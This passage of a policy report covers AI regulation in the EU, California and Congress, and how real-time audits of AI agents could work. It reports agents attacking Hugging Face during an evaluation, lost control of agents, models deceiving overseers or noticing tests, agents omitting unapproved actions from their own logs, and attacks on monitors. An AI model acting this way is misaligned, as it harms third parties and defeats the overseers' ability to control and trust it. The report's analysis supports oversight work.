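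Under Article 112, the Commission "shall, if necessary" propose amendments to the Act as technology develops. Schrepel describes such proposals as merely optional, but the practical difference is small because the Commission decides what is necessary. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list and remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, if overall protection does not fall. Schrepel makes a more important error here, writing that the Commission cannot remove any uses.

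The EU can amend the AI Act quickly when its institutions want to, so the complaint about speed needs qualifying. The Digital Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months. But that law postponed duties, and no measured event forces the institutions to amend the Act.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond. The trigger requires only reporting. Cal OES cannot order a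 developer to stop using a model, and because an incident triggers no restrictions, the law has no procedure for lifting them.

The law sets a high threshold for an incident. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

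An attack on another company may meet none of these conditions. According to a complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, and nobody has reported any injuries. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from reports that companies chose to publish.

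This is a serious weakness because SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices while the state gathers information for later rules. The state does not get that information when a multi-day attack by hundreds of agents does not trigger the reporting requirement. SB 53 also keeps incident reports confidential. Cal OES is due to publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, which should give the first official indication of how often companies have used the reporting system.

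California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The state wants a court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state filed nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so while general law can punish a company for an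 incident like this, it works far too slowly to interrupt one.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline, 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so there is no record of its use. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. Illinois has since also enacted a law. All three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

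### Emergency shutdown in California

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. He revived the idea in September 2026, when he asked a group of experts how the state and companies could make sure that dangerous models can be switched off (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

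The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists three groups of proposals. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more incidents and prepare verified plans to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations have no legal force, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

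Lawmakers introduced two bills based on the recommendations on 7 December, the first day of the new session. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53 by extending incident reporting to events like those of the summer and cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives are at imminent risk. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of both bills, AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research would have to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state.

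AB 1 would also let Cal OES issue emergency orders. Newsweek reports in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) that these could suspend a model's training, use or release. The condition for issuing one is much broader than any threshold in the stock-market or banking rules. Bauer-Kahan's office says an order could, for example, be used to contain a critical safety incident or obtain information about one. Its summary does not state how long an order would last or what a developer must show to have it lifted.

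A developer may also be unable to shut a model down completely. It can switch off the copies on its own servers and on cloud servers it rents. But if it has published the model's weights, or an agent has copied them elsewhere, an order to the developer will not stop those copies from running. A sudden shutdown could also harm hospitals and other customers that depend on the model, so a verified shutdown plan would need to cover what those customers do once the model is off.

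### Speed limits on AI research

The other Californian bill, SB 27, tries to slow AI development before an emergency. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, give the most detailed account. They forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, though they also list many of its faults. The bill's main limits apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP. From 1 April 2027 it would impose two limits on them:

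- A research cap. The developer may use no more than a set percentage of its computing for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.
- A deployment lag. For a set period after the developer last changed a model's weights, it may train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but it may not use the model to automate frontier research.

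The bill leaves both the percentage and the period blank. From July 2027, Cal OES could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or require that a minimum share of computing go to safety.

A cap on the share of computing spent on research takes effect at once, but growth in the developer's total computing can offset it. If a developer spends 60% of its computing on research and the legislature sets the cap at 30%, research computing halves immediately. If the company then doubles its total computing over the next year, research computing returns to its old level. A lag before each new model can be used in research does less at first but becomes more important as AI takes over research. If each model has to wait six months before it can help design the next, a chain of self-improving models can advance by at most two steps a year. Lifland and colleagues favour combining the cap and the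 lag for this reason.

They also identify a large loophole in the exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training methods improve so fast that a new model just below the threshold can probably outperform a larger one that is several months old. A developer could sell access to its biggest model, train a smaller one for its own researchers and start using the smaller one the same day. It could also let a start-up do the research, since start-ups face neither limit. SB 27 lets each developer choose how to count operations, and developers with many kinds of chip have more ways to choose a favourable method.

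Enforcement would also start late. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they use their computing, but the regulator could not audit the figures until independent verification begins in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines. For each violation and each day, the fine could be up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater.

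The definition of the lag could also discourage safety work. Because the lag runs from the last change to the weights, a developer that retrains a model to remove a dangerous flaw would have to wait again before its researchers could use the corrected version, while the flawed version would still be available to them. An exemption for safety fixes would solve this, but someone would then have to check that a fix had not also made the model more capable.

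An April start would be difficult for SB 27, because an ordinary Californian law passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. To start sooner, the legislature would have to pass it as an urgency measure, with a two-thirds vote in both houses. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (2026), neither SB 27 nor AB 1 had gone beyond introduction as of early December, and legislative work begins in earnest on 4 January. Other senators want to go further, with a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

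A leading developer has proposed similar limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an early outline of a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and it would slow progress across the whole frontier. Anthropic has begun a voluntary version of the lag, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a lag of about nine months.

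Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which the law would regulate. That position gives Amodei unusual knowledge of what is practicable and a reason to prefer rules that Anthropic already follows and its competitors do not. Critics of AI regulation often argue that large companies welcome rules because small rivals cannot afford to comply. Mowshowitz answers that the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier companies, so they would put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at a disadvantage. This reply is convincing for a research cap. It is weaker for the exact length of a lag or the choice of what to measure, where a developer may gain from a rule that burdens its rivals more.

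### Bills in Congress

Three federal bills would give the government power to block dangerous models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed within two weeks. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act.

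All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act is the simplest to describe as a trigger, because a developer would need a licence from the regulator before releasing an advanced model. This would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

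None of these bills is likely to pass soon in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The bills also face rival drafts that would override state law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September combined such an override with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced, would set aside state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with parts of the Californian bills. The SAFE AI, FRONTIER and MONITOR texts would leave stronger state laws in force.

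The table compares the main proposals as they stood in early December.

| Proposal | Condition | Consequence | Who decides | Way back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's November recommendations | An emergency, which the summary does not define | Immediate shutdown | The state | Undefined in the summary |
| AB 1 | Broad; a critical safety incident is one example | Order to suspend training, use or release | Cal OES | Undefined in the official summary |
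| SB 27, research cap | $1 billion a year in research spending and a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit on the share of computing used for research | Automatic, once the legislature sets the percentage | Spending falls below the threshold |
| SB 27, deployment lag | Such a developer changes a frontier model's weights | No use of that model to automate research | Automatic, once the legislature sets the period | The period ends |
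| SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts | The government judges a model dangerous | Government may block it | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Unsettled |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | No release without a licence | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval |

### Should a trigger act automatically?

Only the two SB 27 limits in this table would take effect without an official's decision. Supporters of automatic action argue that officials hesitate. Bank supervisors often hesitated even when failing banks were on their own watch lists, and the European Commission may ignore an alert from its own scientific panel. An automatic rule binds the regulator as well as the company. That matters more for AI than for most industries, because the companies are rich, governments want their products, and an agent can do damage before officials meet.

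Automatic rules are also harder for a government to abuse. Lifland and colleagues, who want strong regulation, accept this point. Their August plan starts with simple measures, such as a temporary pause or a requirement to use perhaps 70% of computing to serve customers and 25% for published safety work. Its last step is a limit on risk itself, for example 1% existential risk a month, which independent assessors would estimate. They think this would be the best system if done well, because a company could go faster whenever it had strong evidence of safety. But they warn that it is more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence, because risk estimates are subjective. The choice of limit also matters a great deal, since a constant risk of 1% a month adds up to more than 11% over a year.

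The case for discretion is that thresholds rely on poor measurements. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models based only on their size and cost, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and burden harmless uses of large ones. SB 27 could also miss dangerous smaller models because of its exemption below 10²⁵ FLOP. An official who sees an attack in progress can act on it whatever the model's size. The official can also spare a hospital's system while suspending the same model elsewhere, which a simple threshold cannot do.

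Industry critics worry that an automatic cap would restrict research that may be harmless or useful for safety, and that a vague emergency power would make it risky to build a business on a model the state could suddenly shut down. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who has founded an AI company, argued in 2024 that the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 would deter people from building on open models. Opponents also warn that foreign rivals would continue development, which is partly why Amodei rejects an outright pause. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to copy and fewer research secrets to steal. This is probably true of developers that depend on copying, but it does not apply to one that makes its own advances.

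The industry is less united than it was in 2024. Newsweek reports that Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on AI that does AI research. Some OpenAI employees have publicly backed both Californian bills. Another, who writes as Roon, likes AB 1 but has doubts about capping the share of computing used for research, according to Mowshowitz. These employees were giving their own opinions. Companies that accept the principle may still fight over the numbers, which the legislature has yet to set.

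Civil-liberties critics see the government as the main danger. In 2010, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to a Senate cybersecurity bill that would have given the president emergency powers over private networks. Their concern about vague limits applies even more strongly to AI models, which hundreds of millions of people use to read, write and look things up. An official who can suspend a model during an emergency could threaten to do so to influence what it tells people. The purposes of a shutdown power can also expand. In supporting AB 1, Attorney General Rob Bonta spoke of technology that could hurt children, damage the economy or cause chaos in communities, Newsweek reports. Those are legitimate concerns, but a shutdown power that covered all of them would have almost no limit. In court, free-speech and property rights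 would constrain such a power.

A combined design could meet several of these objections. A measured event, such as an agent's confirmed entry into another company's systems, would automatically suspend that agent for 72 hours, so the response in the first hours of an attack would not depend on officials. To extend the suspension, the regulator would have to publish its reasons and state what the developer must do to end it. Otherwise the suspension would lapse, so officials could not keep the agent switched off simply by doing nothing.

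## How would a real-time audit of an AI agent work?

A real-time audit would handle each of an agent's actions in seven steps: identify the agent and whoever it acts for, record the action, protect the record, check it against rules, raise an alert, respond, and report to the regulator. Most of the parts already exist as products, draft standards or research prototypes.

### One payment, from request to report

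Suppose the purchasing agent asks to pay an €18,000 invoice for gearboxes. The request goes to a payment gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the bank and that the agent cannot alter. The agent presents a credential listing its name and version, its principal (the manufacturer it acts for), its permissions and when they expire. It should not use the purchasing manager's login, because then nobody could tell the agent's payments from the manager's.

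Parts of this step are already in use. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the computing environment it runs in, so stolen credentials don't work elsewhere. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that the receiving site can verify where they came from. A signature proves which agent sent a request, but not that the agent hadn't been manipulated.

The gateway records the request in a protected log and runs the auditor's checks. The checks show that the last human approval is more than a day old, so the gateway holds the payment and alerts the auditor and the purchasing manager. A useful alert names the invoice, the rule and the missing approval. If it reads only "payment anomaly", someone has to find those details first.

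Software can hold a payment immediately while a person decides whether to release it. More serious problems call for stronger responses, from slowing the agent down to cutting off its access to the bank or shutting it down. The agent must not have access to these controls. Stopping the agent does not undo its earlier actions, so someone may still have to recall payments and cancel orders.

A sensible report to the regulator would cover confirmed violations, alerts that nobody answered in time and gaps in the log. It would not need to list every late approval. It should include the original records, because without them the regulator depends on the company's account, as California's regulator did after the Cruise crash.

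### What the log must contain

To reconstruct an agent's payment, an investigator needs a log of the inputs the agent received, each tool it called, the exact values it supplied and the results. The log should also record how the agent divided the task, which plans it rejected and which documents influenced it, though investigators should treat this reasoning only as a lead. It should include the versions of the model, the tools and the company's rules, because any of them may have changed by the time someone investigates. A shared reference number lets the investigator match each entry with the bank's records.

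Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to record the requested action but doesn't require details such as the recipient. If a log contained only the required fields, an investigator could see that the agent had paid an invoice but not whom it had paid.

Zhao recommends starting from the claim that the auditor wants to check. A claim such as "A person approves every large payment" is too vague to check. Someone must first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check the claim, who writes them, and how the auditor will decide whether the claim is "contradicted", "supported" or "undecidable". One well-documented exception is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that no payment is missing from the records.

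In Zhao's main example, an invented firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the separate server that issues approvals had no record of an approval. Because the firm's policy accepts only approvals from the server, this email contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour. The verdict for that email is undecidable, because the lost log might have contained an approval.

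The purchasing manager should likewise approve payments through a system the agent cannot write to, and each approval should name the account and the amount. Otherwise the agent could display an invoice for €1,800 and pay €18,000.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, one of the postponed rules for high-risk systems, requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

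### Making the log tamper-evident

A company that keeps its own log can also edit it. A hash chain makes edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if even one character of the text changes. In a chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function.

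A toy function shows the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment in euros, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Starting from 0, payments of €4,000, €14,200 and €12,000 give the hashes 23, 5 and 7. If someone later changes €14,200 to €1,420, the second hash becomes 29 and the third becomes 78, even though the third payment hasn't changed. Someone could easily find a false payment that gives the same hash as the real one, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

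*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an agent permission system that also numbers the entries. Its checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break and whether an entry is missing or altered. The system can erase the contents of old entries without breaking the chain, which helps with privacy.

Someone with full control of the log can still change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. This can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of a hash kept elsewhere. If the manufacturer sends its latest hash to the auditor every minute, it cannot secretly change anything recorded before the last transmission. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing such hashes on a blockchain and lists timestamping services and public transparency logs as alternatives. Any of these will work if the manufacturer does not control it.

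A log can pass every signature and hash check and still be missing events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a logging system of this kind and explicitly limits its guarantee to the integrity of the events the system receives. Zhao proves that no log written solely by the audited party can avoid this limit. For example, an agent might take two approved actions and log both, or it might also take a third, unapproved action and leave it out. The log would be identical in either case and would pass every check, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot tell which happened.

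Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the software caught all 28.

For payments, the bank already keeps a second log. The auditor can compare it with the agent's log to find payments the agent didn't record and recorded payments that may never have happened.

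### Checking a formal rule by hand

The gateway held the gearbox payment under the rule that every payment above €10,000 must follow a human approval within the last 24 hours. Formally, for every payment p:

if amount(p) > €10,000, there is an approval a with 0 < time(p) − time(a) ≤ 24 hours

A monitor for this rule only has to store the time of the latest approval. The table shows how the monitor processes six logged events, where each payment is a request that the gateway has not yet released.

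| Event | Time | What the log records | Time since last approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | Payment of €4,000 | No approval yet | Passes, since the amount is too small |
| 2 | Monday 10:00 | Manager's approval | | Monitor stores the time |
| 3 | Monday 16:00 | Payment of €14,200 | 6 hours | Passes |
| 4 | Tuesday 09:30 | Payment of €12,000 | 23.5 hours | Passes |
| 5 | Tuesday 11:00 | Payment of €18,000 | 25 hours | Fails |
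| 6 | Tuesday 11:20 | Manager's approval | | Monitor stores the new time |

Event 5 does no harm because the gateway checks before it releases money. The payment waits 20 minutes and goes through after event 6. If the gateway had only logged the payment for a later check, the money would have left without a valid approval, and the approval at 11:20 would not have undone the breach.

Event 4 shows a flaw in the rule. The manager may have approved only the €14,200 payment on Monday, but under the rule that approval also covers every other payment for the next 24 hours. A better rule would require an unused approval that names the same account and amount. The current rule also allows two payments of €9,000 to one supplier, so the auditor would need another rule for totals. Formal rules can be wrong in the same ways as ordinary ones, but testing them on examples reveals the gaps.

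### TRAC: formal rules for agents that use language

Much of what agents do is harder to read than a payment record. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) introduces a family of algorithms called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). A labeller, often a language model, first decides which simple statements, such as "the agent delivered package 2", are true at each step. An exact procedure then applies rules written in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

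After each step, the procedure rewrites the rule as what remains to be done and gives a verdict of "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". If an agent must pick up an object and later put it down, the rule becomes "eventually put it down" once the agent has picked up the object. Alamdari and colleagues prove that with perfect labels, every verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is correct.

The logic counts steps rather than hours, so the 24-hour rule would need a timed version of the logic or a labeller that calculates the elapsed time. Rules that use the word "eventually" are also hard to audit, such as the paper's example that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. An auditor could never prove a violation of this rule from a log, because the payment might still come, so the auditor would have to add a deadline.

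TRAC comes in three versions:

- The basic version keeps its first final verdict. After one violation it reports "violated" from then on and cannot count further breaches.
- The resetting version starts the rule afresh after each verdict, so it can count repeated violations.
- The predictive version simulates several ways the agent might continue and counts how many break a rule. If two continuations in ten do, the estimated risk is 20%. Above a set threshold, it intervenes.

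Alamdari and colleagues tried three interventions. The monitor could remind the agent of the rule, hand the step to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules, or generate five possible outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations.

They tested the resetting version on logs from three simulated settings: truck deliveries, cooking in a text game and school science experiments. Over 40 runs, it detected violations more accurately than AI judges that read the whole log and the rules in plain language. Even with small models as labellers, it beat the largest models used as judges. They produced the correct answers for scoring by running TRAC itself with perfect labels, so the test could not reveal mistakes in how they had translated the rules into logic.

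Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that they struggled mainly with order and timing. In another test, the researchers placed up to 1,000 steps between two events and asked models whether the second had followed the first. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew. The leading models handled this simple rule well but did worse on a complicated one. Newer models may do better, but software that compares timestamps avoids the problem.

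TRAC depends heavily on accurate labels. The six models tested labelled 77% to 79% of statements correctly in the truck setting, 87% to 99% in the cooking game and 98% to 99% in the science experiments. At 98% accuracy, a log with 50 labels contains one error on average, and at 78% it contains eleven. Payment amounts and approval times come straight from structured records, so rules about them should be much more reliable than rules about what an email meant.

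The predictive version also reduced violations. Every combination of agent and setting improved with at least one of the three interventions, without a significant loss in task performance. A company would still have to find out which intervention works for its agent. Simulating several futures at every step multiplies the computation required, and an auditor needs access to the agent's model to do it.

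### Requirements that need judgement

Some duties, such as treating suppliers fairly, taking reasonable care or revealing no confidential information, are hard to turn into formal rules because they depend on meaning. A company could define fairness as asking three suppliers for quotes, but an agent could follow that rule and still ignore two of them. Alamdari and colleagues caution that formal rules can miss much of a social concept, and that choosing what to formalise also means choosing whose interests to put first.

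An AI judge can read the correspondence and assess whether the agent misled a supplier, which comparing timestamps cannot do. But its assessments are less certain, because it may judge the same email differently on another day, miss the same problems the agent misses, or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in the text. The reliability of a formal verdict depends on the records and labels behind it, but an AI judge also adds errors of its own, and someone has to measure how often. A flag from the judge is enough to justify holding a payment for an hour, but a fine should require stronger evidence.

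### Checks before and after an action

A check before an action delays every action, including the harmless ones, but it can prevent the harm completely. A later check causes no delay but allows harm to continue until someone responds. If losses build up at a rate r, the alert takes time d and the response takes time a, the total loss is roughly

r × (d + a)

Suppose a fraudster tricks the purchasing agent into paying €1,000 every 30 seconds. If the alert comes after five minutes and a person needs another ten to stop the agent, the manufacturer loses €30,000, which is too little to set off the €50,000 trigger.

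Software can check a payment in a fraction of a second, while a manager may take hours, so it makes sense for software to check every payment before it goes through and pass only the risky ones to a person. Checks afterwards are suited to actions that are easy to reverse and to patterns that don't show up in a single payment, such as a gradual shift towards one supplier.

Machines that move need checks during an action as well. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that travels at 1.2 metres per second, reacts in 0.25 seconds and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a safety margin of 0.2 metres, the distance it needs to stop is

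1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

If the sensors can reliably confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the monitor should block or slow the movement, regardless of the AI model's confidence. The clear distance can shrink after the robot starts moving.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared advance checks with continuous monitoring on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. Across 1,000 random trials, advance checks stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Two designs that checked only in advance did equally well on this measure but detected none of the violations that arose during a movement. With continuous monitoring, the system detected 61.3% of those violations, and the rate at which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%.

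The 61.3% detection rate largely reflects the sensitivity the researchers chose for the monitor. They set it between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the environment, with an average of 0.6, and the monitor detected violations with roughly that probability. At a sensitivity of 1 it caught 96.4%, but they did not report how many false stops this would cause. The monitor did worst when people came too close to the robot, detecting only 24.8% of cases, because it checked for this only in environments marked as shared with people. On a real robot, this design would not protect someone who unexpectedly entered any other environment.

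The advance checks took less than a microsecond in the simulation, so speed was not the obstacle. Qin and colleagues expect sending messages on a real robot to add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds per call, while an arm's control cycle typically lasts 1 to 10 milliseconds. They would leave the fastest reflexes, such as last-moment collision avoidance, to the robot's own controller.

Designers must also decide what happens if the monitor fails. Qin and colleagues' system halts all actions by default, which could cause harm in the middle of an urgent task. The purchasing agent can stop safely because a late invoice does little harm.

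### Where an audit can attach

An auditor could collect records at four points, each with its own blind spots.

| Point | What an auditor can observe there | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to the model and its answers, across many customers | The deployer's approvals, the final effect of an action, and copies of the model that others run |
| Cloud provider | Which programs run, how much computing they use and where they send data | The purpose of the work, the content of encrypted messages, and agents on private computers |
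| Deployer | The whole task, including tools, business rules and approvals | The model's internal workings, other firms' agents, and anything the deployer leaves out |
| Service acted upon, such as a bank | The action that arrives, in a record the deployer does not write | The agent's reasons and its actions elsewhere |

An audit of the purchasing agent would benefit from using both the bank and the manufacturer. The bank can hold a payment and confirm whether it went through, while the manufacturer's approval system shows who agreed to it. Relying on the manufacturer alone would leave the auditor dependent on the company under audit, but an auditor working only from the bank wouldn't find out if the agent emailed confidential prices to a competitor.

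The gaps grow when a company downloads an openly released model and runs it on its own computers. The developer receives no requests, no cloud provider is involved, and the company can remove any logging software. These models are an estimated three to twelve months behind the best closed ones, so capable agents can also avoid an audit this way. The bank may then be the only place left to monitor the agent. It could refuse agents without a verified identity, but an agent that logs in with a person's password may look just like that person.

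When a task passes through agents from several firms, each firm may have a complete and intact log, but no single log covers the whole chain. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a freight company's agent to arrange a delivery, and that agent books a lorry through a carrier's agent for €3,000, though nobody at the manufacturer approved more than €800. An auditor could not trace the full sequence from any one of the three companies' logs.

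To make the chain traceable, each agent would have to pass on a shared reference number and proof of the original permission, which later agents could narrow but not widen. The carrier's system would then check the booking against the €800 limit and reject it. Technology companies have proposed ways to delegate authority like this, but a single firm that doesn't take part breaks the chain. The manufacturer's auditor would also need the other two companies' logs, which they have no obvious reason to share.

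## Who would do the auditing, with what access and at what cost?

There are four main candidates to audit a company's AI systems. The company can monitor them itself and report what it finds, or hire a private auditor. Outside evaluators can work inside the company with nearly the access of an employee. A regulator can receive a live data feed from the systems. In practice, the people with the most access to a system tend to have it on terms the company sets.

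| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Speed | Cost and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own monitors | None | Everything the company records | Seconds | The company, as part of running the system |
| Private auditor | Weak if the company chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows | Seconds for simple payment checks, weeks or months for a model | Usually the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Better, but the company usually lets them in by choice | Close to an employee's | Days to notice a problem, weeks or months to publish | Donors, the company or both |
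| Regulator's live feed | Strong towards companies, weaker towards the government | Whatever the law makes companies send | Seconds, if software does the checking | Taxpayers or a compulsory levy |

### Company monitors with a duty to report

The manufacturer's finance team can read every message its purchasing agent sends and stop a payment without asking permission. AI developers also know their systems better than outsiders do, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that California's SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices for this reason.

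The weak point is between noticing a problem and reporting it. Cruise left the main fact out of its crash report, and OpenAI filed no report on the RubyGems incident. A duty to report works better when it leaves less to the company's judgment. For example, software could notify the regulator whenever a monitor has been off for more than an hour, whether or not anyone at the company thinks it matters. Employees can also report problems, and SB 53 protects some of those who report serious dangers.

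A company may also overrate its own monitors. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. A test that takes two people three weeks is cheap, and a regulator could reasonably require one every year.

### Private auditors and who pays them

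An outside auditor does not answer to the managers it checks, but it usually needs them to hire it again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

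The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Still, it suggests that AI companies could pay for audits without corrupting them, as long as they pay into a common fund and someone else picks the auditor. Britain's financial regulator already works similarly. The firms it supervises fund it through compulsory fees, but they can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

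California adopted two laws on private AI auditing in 2026, one on independent verification organisations and one on a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help customers find an auditor and help the state track who is in the business. By itself, it doesn't change who chooses or pays the auditor.

A pollution reading also has a right answer, which much of AI safety lacks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside auditors but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make structured, standard claims about risk that someone could prove false. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned during training to do well on that test.

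This is a strong objection to certifying that a frontier model is safe. It is a much weaker objection to checking whether a person approved an €18,000 payment, which an auditor can do today. For the harder questions, Cotra wants the evidence itself to be open, because nobody can develop standards from judgements whose basis is hidden.

### Testing a model before it is finished

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses the model internally, often long before release. Many of these risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. According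 to Apollo, the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and testing the final version could not have caught it.

Apollo has been working to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if companies accept the argument. The point about timing is still persuasive, because an inspector who sees only the finished model can't know what went wrong in training or how the staff responded.

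On October 14, 2026, METR set out what it thinks outsiders should examine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* invites developers to work with it on producing evidence that the public can use. It divides the work into three subjects:

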